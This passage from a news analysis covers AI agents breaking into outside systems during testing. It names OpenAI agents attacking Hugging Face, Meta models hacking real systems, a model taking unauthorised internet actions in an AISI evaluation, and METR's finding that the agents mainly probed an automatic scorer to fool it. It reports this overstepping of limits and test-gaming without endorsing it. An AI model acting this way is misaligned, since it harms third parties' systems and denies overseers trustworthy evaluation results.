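Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's evaluations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so closing accidental connections would not prevent such actions in tests that require access.

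Outside testers offer a developer different skills and some independence. But a tester that works for several companies could use the same faulty set-up for all of them, and agreement between the companies' results would then be less reassuring than it looked. The four Anthropic incidents show how the same fault can recur in one partner's environments across different models and over several months. Good practices can spread in the same way, and a tester that adopts Anthropic's rules might well use them for its other clients.

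Public disclosure had a similar effect. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and Anthropic then urged other laboratories to carry out their own reviews. Until they do, counting incidents is a poor way to compare companies. A developer that has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts may report more incidents than one that has searched none, even if its tests are safer.

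### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, to examine its agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI had at first agreed to two days, but invited them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

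OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. The inquiry therefore did not cover the May warning, which came before the period began, or the staff decisions of 27 June and 5 July, which the questions did not address. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before its publication and did not check its claims.

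METR acknowledges other limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although the researchers stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They also had to rely for much of the analysis on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took time to spot, and the researchers could not rule out that the agents had been deceptive.

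The researchers added that they had been aware that criticising their host might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. This concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

Even with these limits, the inquiry corrected part of OpenAI's account. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood, which had access to the transcripts, found that the agents already had a way to generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. No outsider with comparable access appears to have examined OpenAI's explanation of its staff's behaviour.

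Critics had been asking for more openness since July. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study.

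The August report addressed some of these complaints. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still criticised OpenAI for inadequate monitoring and for omitting the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR's account partly fills that gap by describing instructions for the agents to use only one particular flaw for each task.

OpenAI published less about its own procedures than about its agents. It presented the August report as a technical account and wrote that it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a post released the same day it used the stronger "should have".

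Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Internal messages from 27 June could eventually show whether the on-call staff thought the scanning was normal for a hacking test, feared delaying research or believed they had no authority to stop it.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it more scope to ask such questions. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR could therefore ask employees whether anyone was responsible for reading the network logs before 23 July, which Casar also wants to know.
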